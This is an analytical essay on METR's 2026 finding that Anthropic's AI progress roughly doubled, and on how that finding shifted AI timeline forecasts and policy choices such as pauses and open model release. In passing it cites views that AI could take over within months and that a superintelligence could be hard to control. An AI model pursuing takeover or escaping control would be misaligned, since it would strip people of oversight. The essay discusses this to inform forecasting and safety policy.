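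### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The measurement behind the November revisions came from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They examined Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

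*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. During the same weeks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, which combines many test scores into one. Most of the tests have clear goals and checkable answers. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the annual gain as about 15 points before October 2025 and about 29 points since:

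29 ÷ 15 ≈ 1.9

The 95% interval for this ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. METR also considered evidence it couldn't publish, and judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

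When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how fast its models were already improving, which would favour the lower figure, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would favour the higher one.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

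Readers can check very little of this because METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The redactions cover its grounds for ruling out computing power and for the 80% guess. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not end the argument.

What a company chooses to publish can matter a great deal. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible,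 but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up

Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The day after it appeared, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Her inference needs these assumptions:

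1. Progress means growth in effective compute, the product of training computation and algorithmic gains. A steady rise in the index has to correspond to steady growth in this quantity.
2. Training computation is still growing at its old rate, so algorithms must supply all the extra progress. If they used to supply between half and two thirds of progress, they must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because METR's figure is uncertain and AI may not be responsible for all of it.
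3. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments, and the two matter equally. Economists express this with a Cobb–Douglas formula, in which the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each.
4. AI speeds up the work but doesn't add computing power for experiments. Researchers' work must therefore increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which gives 2² to 3², or 4 to 9 times.
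5. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After months of faster progress, keeping up the pace takes more work than reaching it did, so Cotra raises her estimate of the current speed-up to about 10.

She compares a tenfold speed-up to each researcher living through ten days for every day outside. Ten times as many staff would achieve less, because people in a large team have to divide the work and wait for one another.

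The third assumption is the least secure. Suppose AI has made overall progress 1.72 times as fast (80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9), and that half of progress used to come from algorithms. Algorithms must then improve 2.44 times as fast and, under Cotra's square-root assumption, researchers must work about 6 times as fast. That figure falls to 3.8 if researchers' work matters twice as much as computing power, and rises to 14.5 if it matters half as much.

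METR's lower figure has a similar effect. If overall progress has sped up by a factor of 1.4 and AI again accounts for 80% of the rise, the same formula gives a researcher speed-up of only 2.7. Cotra's broad conclusion still holds, since the researchers' speed-up always exceeds that of overall progress, but the "tenfold" figure depends on both the Anthropic-only measurement and her formula.

She notes that her estimate is close to what Anthropic's staff say informally, that internal models make them about 12 times as fast. These informal reports are weak support for her estimate. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

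Cotra bases her warning about superintelligence within a year on the same loop. If faster researchers produce better AI, and better AI makes them faster still, each year's worth of progress takes less time than the one before. She presents this as a naive extrapolation that holds if the acceleration compounds. METR's figure is an average over about a year, so it can't show whether the acceleration is compounding.

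### Keeping only the runs that fit

The AI Futures Project already had a model in which AI speeds up research, so it could compare METR's result with its own predictions. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They then checked how often their model produced a speed-up that large by November 2026. Fewer than 4% of runs reached it, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive in the group.

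Each run uses a different random draw of inputs. The group kept only the runs that matched the speed-up of 1.7 in November, and the median arrival date for a SAR in those runs was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May gave later dates, because runs already at 1.2 in May had been accelerating less steeply than most runs that reach 1.7 by November.

The group also made several simpler projections:

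| Method | Arrival of SAR |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027, depending on how the calculation treats uncertain inputs |
| Staff's own estimates of their uplift keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| AI keeps taking over Anthropic's research tasks at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
| Each point on the capability index adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
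| Tom Davidson's toy model of software improving itself | Some time in 2027, if a software-only singularity is possible |

All the forecasters concluded that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the conclusion. They calculated that AI's effect on progress was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In its summary line, 凤凰网 reported this as the SAR forecast moving five months earlier, but Kokotajlo's median moved by at least a year.

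Discarding runs is a sound way to learn from a measurement that is known to be correct. METR's isn't, and the surprise itself is a reason for caution. Suppose that a forecaster trusts the model completely and gives a 4% chance to a true speed-up of at least 1.7. Suppose also that METR would report such a figure 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it weren't. The forecaster should then believe it with probability:

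(0.04 × 0.8) ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

A forecaster who adopts 1.7 as a central estimate must either have already doubted the old model or think METR is very unlikely to be wrong by this much. Doubting the old model is reasonable for this group, which has always said that its models leave things out. The group looked for the reason its model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Until it finds one, the February date comes from a model under which the present situation was very unlikely.

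Most of the simpler projections start from Anthropic's scores, its record of its own automation, or its employees' estimates. A mistake at the company could affect several of them at once, so together they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent projections would be.

### Christiano and Patel

In 2022, Paul Christiano gave transformative AI a 25% chance by 2040. In November, he spent three days giving talks on the situation and recorded an interview with Patel. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months at the present pace, and wants development to pause until alignment and security are much better.

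Mowshowitz presents the new forecasts by Christiano and Patel as reactions to METR's report. But Patel also interviewed Christiano at length, and talking to someone he takes seriously could have changed his forecast as much as the data did. We can't separate the two causes now, because that would have required Patel to write down one date after reading the report and another after the interview.

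### Doubts about the doubling

Anthropic's scores jumped when it introduced its Mythos models, and the simplest alternative to a new, faster pace is that this jump was the only change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone were consistent with that explanation. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own successors.) But METR's data on unreleased models show that scores kept rising quickly after the jump, which makes the explanation hard to defend.

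A jump combined with a smaller acceleration still fits the data. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways. With a jump at Mythos, later progress was 1.63 times as fast as before, or 1.69 times if the faster period starts ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the new model. dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and are probably versions of them, so they add less independent evidence than they seem to.

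The apparent acceleration might even be chance, dprkay suggests, because the scores are few and noisy. Hiring is another possible cause, since 2 of the 11 researchers quoted by METR named it as one of the most important factors. One Anthropic researcher favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it. Even so, dprkay's best guess was that progress is now about twice as fast as before, but was closer to 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026. If so, the acceleration is newer than METR's average implies and may be getting stronger.

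Progress also sped up in 2024, before AI did much research. When reasoning models arrived that year, the growth of Epoch AI's index rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. A doubling can therefore have causes other than AI research, and most of METR's case that AI is the main cause this time is not public.

Totals can also mislead because they can accelerate while each part grows at a steady rate. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Throughout that period, OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. The total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it.

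The most direct contrary evidence comes from Google DeepMind, which reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. DeepMind attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

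Both companies' findings could be accurate. Anthropic may have better AI for research or use it more, and METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is roughly what one would expect if only some companies had sped up. DeepMind's report suggests that AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its progress.

Within weeks, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He said this in an interview published on 29 November, which The News International covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Something may have changed since October, or he may have been less precise than the report. For the period up to October, the report is better evidence because it is based on a measured index.

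### Were the updates overdue?

Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the November revisions but was exasperated by their timing. OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work, and he asked what people had expected METR to find. He thinks many of the revisions corrected an earlier failure to update. He puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project does, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

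If he is right, "METR's report changed my mind" is an incomplete explanation. After the report, people may have felt free to believe something they already had reason to believe. Six weeks before it came out, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Opus 5.5. In October, Todd had shown that nearly everyone's forecasts for the previous 18 months were too slow.

Some of the evidence was weaker at the time than it looks now. In July, Kwa (2026) considered Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was as good as before, he calculated that AI coding tools made the company's researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagreed.

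But even a twofold speed-up of researchers implies a modest change in overall progress. Under Cotra's assumptions, with algorithms supplying half of progress, it comes to:

½ × √2 + ½ × 1 ≈ 1.2

Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 this year, which was consistent with the low end of Kwa's estimate. To predict METR's result from the July figures, he would have needed to believe a much larger number, and the main evidence for that was the companies' own claims. Companies raising money have reasons to make their progress sound impressive. METR had no such reason, so its agreement with them was new information, although it depended on their data. Mowshowitz's complaint is fairer as a criticism of people who ignored the subject than of those who had worked out a smaller number.

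### What the earlier debates had settled in advance

Even if forecasters changed their dates in 2026 mostly because of new data, earlier arguments could still have mattered by establishing how to interpret it. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) had singled out AI's effect on the speed of AI research as a key thing to monitor more than a year before the Anthropic assessment. Without earlier interest in that effect, the assessment might not have been made.

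The AI Futures Project had gone further by publishing a model that linked each possible speed-up to a range of later dates. The group could therefore measure how much a result surprised it and revise its forecast within days by a stated procedure. If METR had instead found no speed-up from AI, the same procedure would have required the group to discard its fastest runs and move its dates later. A forecaster who had written nothing down could have kept the same dates after either result.

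Criticism was partly responsible for this. titotal exposed a faulty formula for AI's effect on research in the model's April 2025 version. If that formula had remained, the error would have distorted any comparison with METR's figure. The debate over superexponential time horizons took up far more time but contributed little to the November revision, because METR had measured the pace of progress directly.

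Setting a threshold in advance did not always prevent a dispute. Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, where AI is plausibly the cause. The company said in its share sale filing that it might meet this definition "imminently". Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company already had. The measured ratio is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the company could be above or below the threshold of 2.

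In a 2023 conversation with Kokotajlo and Cotra, Erdil said that news of AI doubling researchers' productivity would leave him far less convinced than Kokotajlo that AGI was close. In November 2026, he was still far less convinced.

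## When does a decision depend on settling the disagreement?

Erdil and Kokotajlo's disagreement about dates does no harm if both would give a government the same advice. Economists measure the value of information by how much it improves people's decisions, and we can judge a debate about AI timelines the same way.

### The point at which the better policy changes

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes, and that powerful AI will arrive in either 2028 or 2040. The emergency programme tests and secures existing AI models now. The long-term programme trains specialists for an institute that opens in 2035. These invented scores show how much good each would do:

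| Programme | AI arrives in 2028 | AI arrives in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 70 | 40 |
| Long-term | 10 | 60 |

If p is the chance of arrival in 2028, the programmes are equally good when:

70p + 40(1 − p) = 10p + 60(1 − p), or p = 25%

The emergency programme is better at any higher probability of early arrival, so a government can be right to choose it even if it thinks AI will probably arrive late.

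Officials who start at 40% would choose the emergency programme, with an expected score of 52. A debate equally likely to leave them at 30% or 50% would be worth nothing to this decision, because they would choose the same programme either way. If the debate were instead equally likely to leave them at 10% or 70%, it could change their choice. At 70% they would keep the emergency programme, but at 10% they would switch and expect 55 points instead of 43. A half chance of gaining 12 points makes this debate worth 6 points.

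Advisers can recommend the same programme without agreeing on the probability. Those at 40% and 80% already do, so resolving their disagreement would not change their advice. Advisers at 20% and 60% recommend different programmes, but if a debate moves the lower one to 35%, they will give the same advice while still being 25 points apart.

A debate can also change the decision without changing anyone's timeline forecast. If officials learned that the emergency programme would score only 10 after a late arrival, the switching point would rise from 25% to about 45%, and officials whose estimate is 40% should choose the long-term programme.

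Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) argued that most new timeline estimates don't change what anyone should do, and that a plan that every small revision upsets is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda largely agreed in the comments. He thought the difference between 2, 5 and 20 years mattered, but finer distinctions often didn't. Another commenter gave an exception, saying that someone deciding whether to specialise in influencing Republicans or Democrats should care a lot about whether AI arrives before January 2029, when the next presidential term begins.

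### Broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks most people should stop trying to work out which camp is right. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) recommends a wide distribution over dates, because well-informed people disagree too much for a narrow one to be reasonable. The forecasters' own distributions are also wide. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

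Someone torn between a forecast of 2028 and one of 2045 should prepare for both, rather than average them and prepare for 2036, which neither forecaster may think likely. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A plan made only for the most likely term would not cover the other 65%.

Ord warns officials against choosing whichever plausible date suits them, and against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, which may not happen until transformative AI arrives. He wants governments to prepare more for early dates. But he suspects that people already working on AI safety neglect slow projects, such as founding a research field. He once thought it was too late to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have much effect. But he sees only a one-in-five chance that transformative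 AI will arrive within five years, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value.

That calculation also has a switching point. If the book would do twice as much good as the best quick project, the book is the better choice as long as the chance that AI arrives first is below 50%. Ord was far from that point, but someone persuaded by METR's November report might be close to it. Someone with a wide distribution could be on either side of it.

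Commenters also objected to Ord's milestone. He describes transformative AI as roughly the point where AI could take over if it had the wrong goals, has made half of people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the pace of technological progress. One commenter on *Broad Timelines* expected the ability to take over to come years after the other two, and wanted a separate distribution for each. Another replied that AI capable of the other two would speed up AI research so much that the ability to take over would soon follow. The first commenter then claimed only that a long gap was plausible.

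The gap matters little to someone deciding whether to write a book, but much more to a government choosing between unemployment insurance and the security of AI models. The date of a precise milestone may also depend on details that are irrelevant to the decision. For example, the date when AI can do 99% of remote jobs may depend on a few jobs that the law reserves for people.

### Plans that have to pick a period

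Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, accepts Ord's argument but points out that each kind of work produces results in a particular period. Policy work inside an AI company can matter very soon, while building a movement takes years. He suggests concentrating on roughly the 30th percentile of one's distribution. For the imaginary forecaster whose median was mid-2029, that is the end of 2027.

He leans toward planning for early AI because fewer people would have time to help, so each would matter more, and because switching from a short plan to a long one is easier than the reverse. But many people in the field are young and will have more influence later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* disputes that early arrival clearly offers more influence. If AI takes longer, governments and companies will have had time to get used to it and will probably be better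 equipped to adopt more advanced systems.

*Timelines to what?* (2026) shows how much this dispute can matter. Its example is a person deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree, which would make their policy work 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036. The essay first counts the years before a median arrival date of late 2033. It then replaces that date with a rough distribution of when people will make the most important decisions about AI: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Finally, it assumes that one person's work counts three times as much before 2029 as in the following eight years, and a third as much after 2036. These assumptions give the following scores for work up to 2036:

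| What counts | Job now | Degree first |
|---|---|---|
| Years before the median date | 7 | 5 × 1.4 = 7 |
| Share of important decisions | 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 | 45 × 1.4 = 63 |
| The same, adjusted for influence | 44 + 24 + 19 = 87 | 43 × 1.4 ≈ 60 |

The options first tie, then the degree wins narrowly, and then it loses badly. The essay says its multiplier of three may be totally wrong, but the degree loses with any multiplier above 1.2, because 15 × 1.2 + 45 = 63. If the multiplier really is three, the share of important decisions before 2029 would have to fall from 15% to below 6% for the degree to win. So this person would learn more from a debate about influence than from another debate about dates.

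### Preparing for several futures

Governments can spread their efforts more widely than one person can. Sarma and colleagues advise them to use AI forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios. Planners choose situations that are plausible, serious and hard to handle, then work out a response to each. They prepare for a war over Taiwan, for example, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

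Some preparations are useful whenever AI arrives, such as hiring technical experts and learning to test AI models. Others depend on when it arrives. Strict safety rules in the near future make most sense if AI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it isn't. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state which assumption each of these date-dependent policies rests on, and to decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider it. Their examples of such evidence are AI that completes several-week software projects by itself and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research, either of which would undermine plans that assume AI will arrive late.

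They don't want these triggers to set off automatic responses. AI has already passed professional exams and exhausted benchmarks designed to last for years, but policy hasn't changed dramatically. Officials find it hard to choose a threshold in advance, and people argue about its significance once AI crosses it. The dispute over whether Anthropic has doubled its pace of progress is a recent example.

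A trigger is also useless if the response takes longer than the time that remains. Suppose a law takes two years to pass and take effect, and that it must be in force before AI's time horizon reaches one working year. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, growth from one month to one year takes:

4.3 × log₂(2,000 ÷ 167) ≈ 15 months

A trigger set at one month would be nine months too late. To leave two years, the government would have to act when the horizon reached about one week. If each doubling took seven months, the one-month trigger would leave 25 months, which is just enough.

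Sarma and colleagues acknowledge this problem. When they wrote, some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years. They say that if those forecasts are right, much of the preparation they recommend would have to happen far faster, or it might come too late. They treat this as a reason to start at once, which is sensible for work that officials can finish quickly but doesn't help with an institution that takes five years to build.

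They also give the arguments against always planning for the earliest date. Safety rules can burden small companies more than large ones. They can also discourage useful research, and officials can't count the inventions nobody pursued. Someone who points only to the worst outcome can justify almost any precaution.

### Choices without a middle course

The decision whether to pause AI development now is harder to hedge. A government can build the ability to enforce a pause without ordering one, and that ability would be useful in many futures. But if superintelligence might arrive within a year, preparing and waiting is in effect a decision not to pause.

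Elmore considers a pause a good idea on almost any timeline. That position is consistent if AI is dangerous enough at every plausible date, but the case for a pause then depends on how dangerous AI is. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce the total risk to humanity only if the risk from AI is high compared with other risks, because superintelligence could also protect people from those other risks. Suppose a ten-year delay cuts AI risk from 10% to 7% by giving researchers more time. If other dangers that superintelligence would have removed add 0.1 percentage points of risk a year, the delay removes three points of risk and adds one. If they add 0.5 points a year, the delay adds five points, which is more than it removes.

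People also disagree about the best time for a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this choice mathematically. Stronger AI can make safety research more productive, and knowledge gained later has less time to lose its value as AI develops. Both are reasons to wait, but waiting exposes people to the dangers of whatever companies build in the meantime. The best date therefore depends on how productive safety research would be, which is uncertain.

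Timing also matters in campaigning for a pause. A commenter on Elmore's post cited the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that campaigning too early could spoil the chance of reaching an agreement when AI is improving fastest. Elmore replied that the campaign will gain influence with time, and that people respond better to a warning if they already know the proposal. Another commenter said that anyone working on a pause would need to know how soon alarming incidents might occur and how quickly to spend their money.

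Governments face a similar choice about who should have powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute lists many measures that should help whatever AI becomes, including early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They make an exception for measures that spread AI widely, such as releasing models for anyone to download. These would strengthen society's defences if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

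Narayanan and Kapoor also reject calculations based on the probability of an AI catastrophe, because forecasters have neither similar past events nor a precise model from which to estimate it. They prefer policies that do no harm if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. They acknowledge that open release may not meet that standard, but they think restricting access would fail it too, because restrictions are hard to enforce and make everyone depend on a few companies. A government that permits open release is acting as if the danger is tolerable, even if it never estimates the probability.

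For choices like these, people have to argue about the assumptions themselves. Matrice Jacobine, commenting on Elmore's post, complained that forecasters refine estimates that barely affect the predicted date instead of studying the premises that determine it. Jacobine's examples include whether AI could rapidly improve its own software and whether alignment is easy. The answers would also bear on whether to release models openly and whether slowing AI matters more than staying ahead of China.

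### What the debate costs

Forecasts can change the events they are about. Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular rate became a target for the industry, and Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues think AI forecasts could have similar effects. Early dates attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while late dates may encourage complacency. Shared dates can also help people coordinate safety research.

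titotal feared that investors who believed in early dates but not in the danger would pour money into the race. Ben West, a co-author of METR's time-horizon paper, had worried about this before publication but saw little sign of it afterwards. In a comment on Elmore's post, he said that the venture capitalists he encountered mostly wanted to back small companies building products on existing models, and that he had noticed no jump in Nvidia's share price. This is weak evidence, since he was writing only weeks after the paper came out and acknowledged that the people who contacted him were not typical. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* thought the harm had already happened, because Anthropic and others use the possibility of early AI to justify building it themselves.

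Readers also tend to ignore the caveats. Ord expects many of them to treat AI 2027 as a failed prediction if that year passes uneventfully, and to trust its authors less about later dates. He suspects most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

Debate also takes time. Judging by the median hours on each side, the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate on AI risk took its participants about 1,200 hours in total, or a little over half of one person's working year. That is worthwhile if it improves one large government decision, but not if everyone involved would have done the same thing anyway.

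Following the debate can also lead to worse decisions. Elmore describes people who abandon projects that would peak in 2029, then spend months looking for a faster project and end up with a worse one. They treat a median date as a deadline, although a project can do good before it peaks and AI may well arrive later.
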